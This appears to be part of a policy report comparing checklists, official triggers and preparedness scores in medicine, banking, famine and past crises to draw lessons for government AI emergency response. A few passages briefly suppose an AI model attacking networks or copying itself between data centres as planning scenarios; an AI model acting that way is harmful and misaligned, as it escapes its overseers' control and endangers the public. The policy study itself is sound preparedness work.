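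Surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made Ontario's checklist look more effective than it was, so a background trend is a poor explanation for the weak result there. A better explanation may be that staff didn't always use the list properly, even when hospitals reported that they had. Hospitals across the province reported compliance of at least 98 percent after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39 percent of operations. Deaths fell only among those patients, but this doesn't prove that completing the list saved lives, because staff may be more likely to skip it when a patient is already in grave danger.

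Staff are more likely to skip checklists in emergencies. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38 percent of emergency operations and had marked the surgical site in only 20 percent.

Training may also have made a difference. At the eight hospitals, a local leader introduced the list after learning where the hospital's practice was weak, and the lead researchers visited every site. Ontario didn't require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or something similar, so a complete lack of preparation cannot explain the difference in results. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies that found large effects combined the list with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists that covered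 a patient's whole stay.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues also saw how much local support mattered. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practice, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little. A government agency ran the programme, and some doctors saw the programme as another order from above or suspected that officials would use their infection data to shame them. In Michigan, a prestigious university and the state hospital association were in charge, and staff from all the units met every six months in workshops that they gradually came to lead.

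Later reviews have not settled the argument over the surgical checklist. de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 studies, only four of which had a control group from the same period. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Postoperative adverse events inconsistently improved*, a summary of that review, complications fell in poorer settings but the checklist did not appear to work in developed countries. In several studies, deaths fell while complications did not, which is hard to explain if the checklist works by preventing complications. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) notes that researchers have rarely described how teams actually go through the checklist. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) have since studied that question, and the summary of their study, in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the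 Hybrid OR*, still describes the evidence on effectiveness as mixed.

A government that orders every department to adopt an AI checklist and report its compliance would be repeating Ontario's approach. It could easily get near-perfect compliance scores without any evidence that anyone is better prepared.

### Cash before a flood

In July 2020, the World Food Programme used flood forecasts to trigger cash payments to households along a river in Bangladesh. According to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, the programme had already registered vulnerable households, written rules for when and where to act, and arranged the money. Aid agencies normally have to show that people need help before they can raise funds.

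The payment was $53 per household and reached about 145,000 people. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* reports that it arrived 100 days earlier than WFP's aid did after the 2019 floods. Centre for Disaster Protection's *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response* puts the number of households at about 23,000 and describes the flood as the second highest since 1989.

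The speed of the flood also created a comparison group, because administrative problems during the rushed roll-out left some households without the cash. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) compared these households with similar ones that received it. According to Anticipation Hub's summary of the study, households with the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating, 12 percent more likely to evacuate and 17 percent more likely to move their livestock to safety. In a later version of the study, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2024) report that recipients lost fewer assets and were still better off three months after the flood.

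This is good evidence that the cash helped, although the researchers didn't assign it at random, and the households that missed out may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure. It is weaker evidence for the trigger, because the main comparison was between cash and no cash and doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Pople and colleagues do find that paying one day earlier near the flood's peak made households better off, which suggests that timing mattered. A direct test would compare the trigger with the decisions of officials who had the same money and forecasts but no fixed rule. The study also covers only a flood that did arrive, so it cannot show what false alarms would cost.

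Much of the time saved probably came from the preparations behind the trigger. An AI trigger would need similar preparations, such as signed contracts with outside experts, a budget that officials can spend immediately and an up-to-date list of the computing companies they may need to call. Without these, officials could receive a warning on time and still spend weeks arranging the response.

### Design rules

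Few of these studies tested one feature of a checklist at a time, so the rules that follow are reasonable inferences from programmes that worked or failed. The most obvious is to keep the list short. The surgical list averages about six items at each of its three pauses, and Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* recommends that checklists be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world. A government could similarly have one page for the first hour of an AI emergency, another for the first day and a third for the decision to stand down.

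Precise wording matters because a vague item is easy to tick. The surgical item on antibiotics specifies a drug, a time limit and an exception. The table shows four surgical items adapted to an imagined emergency in which a model is attacking computer networks.

| Surgical item | Possible item for an AI emergency |
|---|---|
| Everyone has given their name and role | Everyone on the call has given their name, agency and what they have authority to order |
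| The patient has had antibiotics in the past 60 minutes, or does not need them | The developer has confirmed in the past 60 minutes that public access is off, or the minister has decided to leave it on |
| The surgeon has described critical steps and expected blood loss | The technical lead has described the worst likely development in the next six hours and how officials would notice it |
| The team has the equipment it needs | The lawyer has the draft order open and knows who must sign it |

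Someone should read the items aloud and wait for an answer. The nurse does this in the surgical list's final check, so the surgeon doesn't have to operate and keep track of the list at once. In a government crisis room, a duty officer could read while the minister decides. Michigan's experience suggests that the reader should also be allowed to stop the meeting when someone skips an item. A junior official would find it difficult to stop a minister, so the minister should agree to the rule beforehand.

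Teams also need to rehearse, especially any task that requires skill. In *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, trauma teams gained about as much shared understanding of their teamwork from simulation training with a checklist as with an algorithm. Practising together may therefore matter more than the format of the aid. Officials should carry out the steps during rehearsals, for example by calling the developer's emergency number at night to check whether anyone answers.

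To guard against choosing the wrong list, the first page could contain only steps that are useful in almost any AI emergency, such as preserving records and finding out who can shut the system down. A later item could ask what evidence would show that officials have misunderstood the problem. Departments should be able to adapt the wording to their own work, as the eight hospitals did, but someone from outside should check whether they use the list. *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot* made this kind of check by comparing video of 45 operations with what staff had entered in patients' records. Governments could do the same with recordings of their exercises.

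### What does not transfer to a cabinet

Doctors know most of the right steps in a cardiac arrest because they have treated many cases. The researchers in the 2013 trial could therefore list the correct actions and count how many each team missed. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that is copying itself between data centres. Shutting down a cloud provider might contain the model, or it might cut off hospitals for no benefit. If a checklist included the wrong action, officials would make the mistake faster.

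A surgical team also shares the goal of keeping the patient alive. Ministers may disagree about whether to protect the public from a small risk of catastrophe, keep an important company running or avoid falling behind a rival country. A checklist can require them to decide by a deadline, but it doesn't settle which goal should come first. Unlike surgeons, governments may also face an opponent, such as a hacker who has seen the checklist and can plan around it.

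It is hard to learn whether a list works when the events it covers are rare. Ontario's study covered more than 200,000 operations and still could not establish whether the checklist had slightly reduced deaths. A government may face only a few serious AI emergencies in a decade, with no comparison group, so it will have to judge its list mainly by exercises and near misses.

The hospital evidence applies best to the parts of a government's response to an AI risk that have a correct answer. Officials can establish in advance which law allows an inspection, who can sign an order when the minister is abroad, how to reach each developer at night and which allies to inform. A short, rehearsed list of these details would probably help. Deciding whether to switch off a widely used model is different, and no trial has tested whether a checklist improves that decision.

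## How accurate official triggers and preparedness scores have been

A checklist is of little use if its trigger fires at the wrong time. Governments already have official triggers for epidemics, failing banks and famines, and researchers have compared several of them with what happened afterwards. The main rule for reporting epidemics flags nearly every dangerous outbreak but also many harmless ones, while a US rule for weak banks usually fired too late to save them. Researchers have also tested scores that rate countries' preparedness, a method that a new international report applies to AI.

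### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that might become an international health emergency. Annex 2 of the regulations lists four questions for officials to answer:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
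- Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Suppose a hospital reports a cluster of severe pneumonia that has killed two nurses, and no laboratory can identify the cause. The impact is serious and the event is unusual, so the government must report it even without evidence that the disease has spread abroad. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. If fewer than two answers are yes, officials reassess the event when they know more.

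Officials must report even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), without going through the four questions. For diseases on a separate list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, they must always go through the questions but don't have to report every case. An amendment that countries adopted in June 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), adds clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause to the events that officials must assess. The first known cases of Covid-19 fit that description.

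Officials who receive the same facts often answer the questions differently. For the survey *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the national offices that handle notifications, and 142 of the 193 offices replied. Seven experts judged the same events, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them agreed on it. The typical office agreed with the experts on four of the five events they would have reported, but on only two of the four they would not have reported. The experts were too divided to set a standard for the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.

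Offices mostly agreed when the facts were plain, and none disputed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious. They disagreed over whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, because Annex 2 doesn't specify how large a rise has to be. On ten occasions, fewer than 60 percent of offices gave the same answer to one of the four questions, and five of those concerned the risk of international spread. The researchers suggested a clearer definition of "significant risk" and more specific criteria for common events.

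Almost two-thirds of the offices also broke the two-answer rule at least once. Across the nine events to which the rule applied, offices found at least two conditions met in 71 percent of their assessments but judged the event notifiable in only 66 percent. Breaking the rule helped, because the typical office correctly dismissed two of the four minor events and would have dismissed only one if it had followed the rule strictly, without recognising significantly more of the important events. This somewhat supports letting a named official override a trigger. However, the experts always followed the rule and got better results by answering the questions differently, so clearer questions might work as well as more discretion.

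The survey measured what officials thought they should report, but a real notification can be politically damaging. Some may have chosen to notify because it seemed the more responsible answer. The survey ran from November 2009 to January 2010, after WHO raised its swine flu pandemic alert to the highest phase. The alert may have made officials more cautious than usual.

### How many of the alarms were false

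*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger test using 175 real past events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance in an old one. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each event, using only information available at the time. Three experts who didn't know those results then judged, with hindsight, whether each event had been of international concern.

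| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 required notification | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2 did not require notification | 2 | 49 |

The rule missed only two of the 46 important events, but 80 of its 124 alarms were false. An alarm was less informative than the lack of one. Before the rule was applied, an event had a 26 percent chance of being important. An alarm raised that chance to 35 percent, while a decision not to notify lowered it to 4 percent.

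This many false alarms is acceptable because a notification takes little effort and only obliges WHO to look at the event. WHO's director-general decides separately, with advice from a committee of experts, whether to declare an emergency. By the cost-loss rule, a 35 percent chance of danger easily justifies a phone call but might not justify closing a border. Edelstein and colleagues make a similar judgement, though they warn that false alarms could become a burden if countries used the notification rule much more often.

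Some of the four questions were better predictors than others. The investigator's early answer matched the experts' later view 96 percent of the time for travel or trade restrictions and 81 percent for international spread, but only 58 percent for whether the event was unusual and 50 percent for whether it was serious. AI escalation criteria modeled on the health rules should therefore define "serious" and "unusual" more precisely. Edelstein and colleagues recommend tightening these two questions if WHO needs to reduce false alarms, but they value the loose wording because it can cover unforeseen threats.

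The study probably overstates the share of false alarms in practice, because officials dismiss many minor events before they consult Annex 2. It also relied on one investigator, who could recognise famous outbreaks from the descriptions.

Even a sensitive rule works only if officials receive the information and are willing to pass it on. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found national offices were not yet a major source of early information about outbreaks. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 133 offices, suggests some reasons. Although 89 percent of those who answered thought the 24-hour deadline was reasonable, 40 percent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO. More than a quarter worried that contacting WHO early would attract unnecessary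 media attention, and 18 percent feared unnecessary trade or travel restrictions.

The offices also had much better access to data on some hazards than on others. Almost 95 percent had access to data on new types of influenza, but only 34 percent had data on bioterrorist attacks and 29 percent on radioactive or nuclear spills. The notifications may reflect these differences. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, 12 of the 24 events that the United States had reported by December 2011 were linked to influenza. An AI office that received reports only from cybersecurity agencies would probably have a similar bias toward cyber incidents, whatever its official trigger covered.

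### Extra capital when lending grows too fast

Banking regulators have tried to use numbers instead of vague words such as "serious". In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a formula for deciding when banks should hold extra capital. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Committee wanted banks to build up more during lending booms, because these often end in a crisis.

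The indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. Regulators divide all lending to households and businesses by the country's annual economic output, and then subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. The extra capital, or buffer, is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. It is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5 percent when the gap is 10 points or more. Between those points it rises in a straight line:

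buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If lending equals 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

The gap has a fairly good record as an early warning. In 2014 Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius compared indicators of banking crises and found that the gap performed best at long horizons, which are useful because banks normally get up to a year to raise the extra capital. Closer to a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spent on debt payments was the better indicator. However, the Committee chose its thresholds after studying past crises, including the one that began in 2007, so the thresholds' fit to those crises is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

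Critics have focused on the trend. When lending rises quickly, nobody can tell at the time whether the rise is a temporary boom or a lasting change, so later figures may greatly change the estimate of today's trend. In 2011 Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl compared the US gap as regulators would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself, and most came from changes in the estimated trend, not from corrections to the underlying figures. In the example above, if a later estimate put the trend at 150 percent, the gap would fall to zero and the bank would have raised $1.25 billion unnecessarily.

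Defenders of the gap reply that it only needs to predict crises, even if the trend later turns out to be wrong. That is reasonable for past data, but the gap has other problems. A long boom raises the trend, which can hide the start of the next boom. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina pointed out in 2011 that the ratio can also rise in a recession simply because GDP falls, so a regulator who followed the formula mechanically might demand more capital when banks could least afford it.

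The Committee presented the formula as a guide and expected regulators to use their judgement. The Bank of England did so in November 2017, when it raised its buffer to 1 percent even though Britain's gap was well below zero. In most countries the gap is therefore an indicator with thresholds but not a trigger.

### A bank trigger that fired too late

The United States has a compulsory trigger for weak banks. After hundreds of savings and loan institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to take stricter measures as a bank's capital falls, a system known as prompt corrective action. The table gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis. A bank entered one of the first two categories if it missed any one of the three ratios.

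| Category | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less |

Undercapitalised banks had to produce a plan to restore their capital, and regulators generally had to close critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days. The main aim was to deal with failing banks before they cost the government's deposit insurance fund any money.

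The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010, and that 270 of them failed in that period. Another 25 banks failed without first crossing a capital threshold, so 92 percent of the banks that failed had crossed one beforehand. There were also few clear false alarms, since only 30 of the 569 banks were still open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

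Despite this accuracy, the trigger didn't achieve its aim. All 270 banks that failed after crossing a threshold caused losses to the insurance fund. Their median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, almost the same as the 29.1 percent for banks that failed without crossing one. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the rule seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

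The rule was late because capital is a lagging indicator. When borrowers stop paying, a bank may take months to record the loss, and its capital falls only then. GAO compared banks that later failed with healthy ones and found that bad loans had diverged much earlier:

| Start of year | Bad loans at banks that later failed | Bad loans at healthy banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.7% of assets | 0.5% of assets |
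| 2007 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2008 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 2009 | 10.1% | 2.7% |

GAO then combined several indicators, including bad loans, earnings and how easily the bank could raise cash. Using data from early 2008, its model estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold, and about 3 percent for healthy banks. Most of the indicators came from research published in the 1990s, so GAO didn't pick them with hindsight, although it added a new measure of how concentrated a bank's loans were.

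Bank regulators often failed to act on the warnings they already had, so better indicators would not have been enough. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Regulators had plenty of time and the discretion to act, but in many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold.

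A compulsory trigger based on the earlier signs would have caused many more false alarms. At the end of 2009, 702 banks were on the government's list of problem banks, and 157 banks failed in 2010. Even if all of the failed banks had been on the list, only 22 percent of the listed banks would have failed within the year. Regulators could reasonably require a listed bank to stop risky lending, but closing all of them would have destroyed hundreds of banks that might have survived. Requiring limited measures at the early threshold and closure at the late one would fit these figures better than doing either alone.

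Regulators told GAO that the rule did give state officials a legal basis for closing banks when they were under heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day deadline also gave possible buyers time to examine a bank, which led to higher bids. A late trigger can still prevent further delay and make the clean-up more orderly.

In 1991, long before the crisis, GAO reported that capital had usually lagged behind other signs of trouble in a sample of 72 cases. It called capital a lagging indicator again in early 2007. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital limited its effect. After the crisis, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other indicators.

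Bank regulators considered triggers based on factors other than capital but didn't adopt them. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, although GAO found that both had strong capital measures in 2022. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* review, supervisors downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. GAO has since repeated the case for triggers based on factors such as interest rate risk and poor management. Three decades of audits did not lead regulators to replace the capital-based trigger, so a government that adopts an AI trigger should set a date for reviewing it and name someone who must respond to the findings.

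### Famine warnings that donors heeded too late

Aid agencies and governments grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a scale from 1 (minimal) to 5 (famine). An area is in famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a district of 500,000 people, that is 100 deaths a day. The death rate is a lagging indicator, so an official famine declaration always comes after many people have died.

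Analysts can give earlier warnings by forecasting rainfall, harvests and food prices. In August 2010 the two main warning services for Somalia, one funded by the United States and one run by the United Nations, began to warn that drought would cause a food crisis. By March 2011 they were warning of possible famine if the spring rains failed. The rains failed, and on 20 July the UN declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia. Most of the extra donor money arrived only after the declaration.

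Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died otherwise. UN officials have since said that about half of the victims died before the famine was declared.

Aid was delayed partly because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled aid agencies, and because agencies feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism laws if supplies reached the group. But many donors also waited for certainty, and no rule required them to release money when forecasts reached the classification's thresholds. The flood programme in Bangladesh avoided this problem by arranging the payments before the forecast arrived.

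In 2017 forecasters again warned of famine in Somalia. Donors responded much sooner than in 2011, and the country avoided a famine. Aid agencies also had better access this time, so the earlier money was not the only reason. Two accurate warnings are also little evidence of how often such forecasts are wrong, which a government would need to know before making spending automatic.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

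Preparedness scores rate a country's ability to respond, whereas triggers are meant to detect a particular danger. The best-known score is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019. Researchers used public information to score 195 countries out of 100 in areas such as laboratories, emergency plans and health care. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain came second, but within three years the United States had reported more than a million deaths from Covid-19.

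WHO's Joint External Evaluations rely less on documents. Foreign experts visit countries that volunteer, discuss each country's evidence with local officials, and grade the country from 1 to 5 on dozens of capacities.

Early studies of the pandemic found that neither score predicted which countries would do well, and some found more reported deaths in countries with higher scores. These comparisons were misleading for two reasons. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Almost a quarter of Italians are over 65, compared with less than 3 percent of people in Niger. Countries with good laboratories and death records also counted more of their dead. India reported about 480,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while WHO estimated 4.7 million deaths caused directly or indirectly by the pandemic, a figure India's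 government disputes.

Later studies tried to correct for both problems but disagreed. A 2022 analysis in *The Lancet* covered 177 countries, using estimates of true infections and deaths and adjusting for age and other factors. Neither the Index nor the Joint External Evaluations explained much of the difference between countries, but infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another more.

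Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. They compared each country's excess deaths with the number expected for its age structure, and adjusted for income. After these adjustments, countries with higher Index scores had lower mortality. However, this result held for only one set of excess-death estimates. It disappeared with estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which relied more on reported deaths. Several of the researchers had helped produce the Index or worked for an organisation behind it.

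The idea that better-prepared countries did worse is therefore probably a statistical illusion, but the evidence that higher-scoring countries protected people better is still weak. One explanation is that the scores measured what governments had, and some governments didn't use it. A country may have excellent laboratories and a detailed plan while its leaders delay testing or contradict their own experts. The scores are still useful as an audit of which countries lack a laboratory or a trained team, but they are much less reliable as forecasts of how a government will behave.

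### Grading countries on AI

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* applied a similar method to AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the project. They assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using 130 yes-or-no facts from public sources. They graded each country on each indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D.

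One indicator covers emergency response. It is based on six facts:

- An emergency plan or response procedure covers AI.
- Agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating in an emergency.
- The country has held exercises involving AI scenarios since 2024.
- It has handled actual AI incidents since 2024.
- It has published reviews, investigations or improvements after incidents.
- It has records of restoring systems or checking that corrections worked.

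A country gets an S if it has a plan, has handled a real incident, has produced a review, and has either coordination arrangements or recovery records. Around 40 percent of countries received an S or an A, grades the researchers interpret as a sign of relatively stable arrangements. About two-thirds received one of these grades for monitoring risks, but only around a quarter did for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30 percent did for cross-border notification and joint exercises. If these grades are right, many governments have arrangements for noticing AI risks but not for responding to them.

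The method avoids some weaknesses of the health scores. To count a rule as implemented, the researchers require records of action, such as an investigation or an exercise, and not just the rule itself. They also don't add the grades into a national total or rank the countries.

Even so, the scheme mostly records whether something happened, not how well it went. A government that took three weeks to answer an urgent report could get the same credit as one that took three hours. The top grade for emergency response, an S, doesn't require an exercise. A country would receive it if it had a plan mentioning AI, had written down how its agencies should coordinate, and had dealt with one case of deepfake fraud and published a review of it. Another country could hold a demanding exercise every month and receive no more than an A because it had not yet had a real incident to handle.

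Relying on public information also favours open governments. A country that keeps its emergency plans secret may be better prepared than its grade suggests, and the researchers acknowledge that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove an arrangement doesn't exist. Rich countries did better overall, as they did on the Global Health Security Index, but some of that difference may reflect how much they publish.

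Nobody can yet compare the grades with results in a major AI emergency, but researchers could run the same surprise exercise in several countries and measure how long officials take to reach the developer, find the right legal power and issue an order. If countries with an S were no faster than those with a C, the grades would be a poor guide to readiness. A convincing test would need more than 24 countries. With 24, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, and France, Germany and Italy are not fully independent cases because they all get credit for the same EU laws.

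## What happened to prepared plans in past crises

A government can score well on preparedness and still ignore its plan in a crisis. Britain in 1914, the US Treasury in 2008 and Taiwan in 2020 all used what they had prepared. But in 2020 the White House set aside a playbook for epidemics, and Britain found that it had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic. Two warning signals, a global scale for influenza and a US terror alert, worked badly. These cases matter for AI because some proposals for AI emergencies copy pandemic plans, including the one in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*.

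### Britain's War Book

Before the First World War, a committee of British ministers, officers and officials compiled the War Book, which listed what each department had to do as the country moved from peace to war. Officials drafted the telegrams, proclamations and orders in advance, so that clerks could send them as soon as the Cabinet gave the instruction.

*CAB11-57-14*, a defence scheme in Britain's National Archives, divides the move to war into two stages. The precautionary stage began when relations with a maritime power were so strained that the government thought precautions desirable, and the war stage began when war broke out. Each stage had its own orders. Deciding when to begin the precautionary stage was a matter of judgement, so under the War Book the Foreign Secretary, who followed the diplomacy most closely, had to advise the Cabinet when precautions were necessary.

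The Cabinet began the precautionary stage on the morning of 29 July 1914. According to History Today's *Spying for the Kaiser*, it acted under pressure from Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, and by half past three that afternoon the army was already recalling troops from leave. Luck also helped, because the navy had held a test mobilisation earlier that month, and the Admiralty stopped the fleet from dispersing as the crisis worsened.

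The War Book left the hardest choices to ministers. They argued until the last days over whether to enter the war, and on 5 and 6 August they were still discussing how many divisions to send to the continent and where. The plan also covered little beyond the start of the war, and by the spring of 1915 the army was short of shells.

Officials kept revising the book between the wars. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, the government mobilised the fleet and handed out gas masks, which served as a rehearsal. In August 1939 Parliament passed an emergency powers act in a single day, and officials had already drafted many of the regulations to go with it. About 1.5 million people left the cities in the first days of September under the official evacuation scheme. The government carried out the plan efficiently, but the planners had wrongly expected immediate air raids. Heavy bombing didn't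 begin for about a year, and by then many families had brought their children home.

### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" plan

In February 2008 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to work with the Federal Reserve on options for a worsening financial crisis, according to Brookings (2018), a Washington think tank. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed a few weeks later. Two of Paulson's advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, then wrote a memo on what the government could do if the whole banking system ran short of capital. In April they and Paulson took the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. They called it "Break the Glass", after the glass that covers a fire alarm.

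Swagel (2009) recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen drafts and offered four options:

- Buy the bad mortgage securities that banks held.
- Insure those securities against losses.
- Buy stakes in the banks, which would give them capital directly.
- Refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

The advisers had seen estimates that US financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities, and they had in mind a $500 billion fund. But every option needed an act of Congress, and Swagel could not imagine Congress agreeing while the economy was still growing. Paulson and Bernanke could ask for the money only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

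Events came close to this prediction. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund two weeks later, and Congress approved it on 3 October after markets had fallen sharply. The Treasury had asked for the money mainly to buy bad securities. On 14 October it announced that it would buy stakes in banks instead, which it could do faster, and it eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to another chapter from Brookings (2018). The rescue thus drew on the memo for the idea of one large fund and for an option its authors had already considered, but the size of the fund and the main tool changed.

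Another episode from the same year shows how much the missing legal power mattered. In July 2008 investors lost confidence in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies with implicit government backing. Paulson asked Congress for new powers on 13 July and had them by 30 July. Swagel recalls that the law let the companies' regulator take control of them without consulting Congress, though nobody had expected to use that power so soon. The government took control on 7 September. The same officials handled both problems within a few months, so differences in skill or leadership cannot explain why they could act on the mortgage companies before a collapse but on the banks only after one. But Congress granted the July powers only because markets were already in trouble.

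### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan's government wrote much of its list of COVID-19 actions during the crisis, although it is often given as an example of a government that had its checklist ready. Stanford's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command* reports that the government produced and carried out at least 124 action items in about five weeks. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) titles its list "Actions Taken" and records what officials did by date.

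Taiwan had prepared the means to act. The SARS outbreak of 2003 hit the island badly. In 2004, the government created a National Health Command Center to connect central, regional and local authorities, according to Wang and colleagues. Taiwan Today reports that regulations from the same year allowed the government to set up a special command centre in a major health emergency. Airports still had the thermal cameras they had installed for SARS. The table gives some of the early steps.

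| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Officials board direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms |
| 20 January 2020 | The government activates the epidemic command centre |
| 24 January | It bans the export of surgical masks |
| 27 January | Agencies add patients' recent travel history to the health insurance database |
| 31 January | The government requisitions surgical masks |
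| 6 February | Mask rationing begins, and the government bans all international cruise ships |
| 17 February | Factories make 5 million masks a day, about double their capacity in January |

On 21 February the education ministry also issued triggers for suspending classes and closing schools. One case in a class of younger pupils would suspend that class for 14 days, and two cases in a school would close the school for 14 days. If a third of the schools in a district had closed, the others would close too. Most of these rules had a built-in end date, and officials wrote them after learning something about the disease. A standing checklist may not need every threshold in advance if it names a body that can set them quickly.

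Taiwan recorded only seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, partly because it had prepared. It is also an island with few points of entry, and its officials distrusted China's early figures because of what had happened with SARS. New Zealand, another island country, recorded about 25 deaths that year even though its pandemic plan was for influenza. Taiwan's preparations also had gaps. Very few people there had been vaccinated when the virus spread in May 2021, and hundreds died.

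### The White House playbook

American officials had a pandemic plan before Ebola reached the United States in 2014, but it was for influenza. Amy Pope of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, said the plan did not fit Ebola, according to notes published by the One Health Commission. The council's staff therefore wrote a broader plan, the 69-page *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016), which listed new coronaviruses among the diseases of special concern.

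The playbook had one set of colour-coded stages for outbreaks abroad and another for outbreaks that threatened the United States. For each stage it listed questions, the agencies that should answer them and the decisions that might follow. The table gives examples from the domestic part.

| Stage | Threshold | Example of a question | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | No specific threat | – | – |
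| Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere, of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Can local authorities diagnose and trace cases? | Plan for federal action |
| Credible threat | Several confirmed cases anywhere, or a significant potential for a public health emergency | Is testing keeping up? | Consider declaring an emergency and restricting travel |
| Later stages | Rising US cases, or a state asks for help | Is there enough money? | Decide whether to use the national stockpile |

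By mid-January 2020, Chinese authorities had confirmed dozens of cases of the new coronavirus, enough to reach the "credible threat" stage of the US National Security Council's pandemic playbook. One of the playbook's early questions was whether health workers had enough protective equipment. Politico concluded on 25 March that the federal government should have started trying to buy this equipment at least two months earlier, according to KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020).

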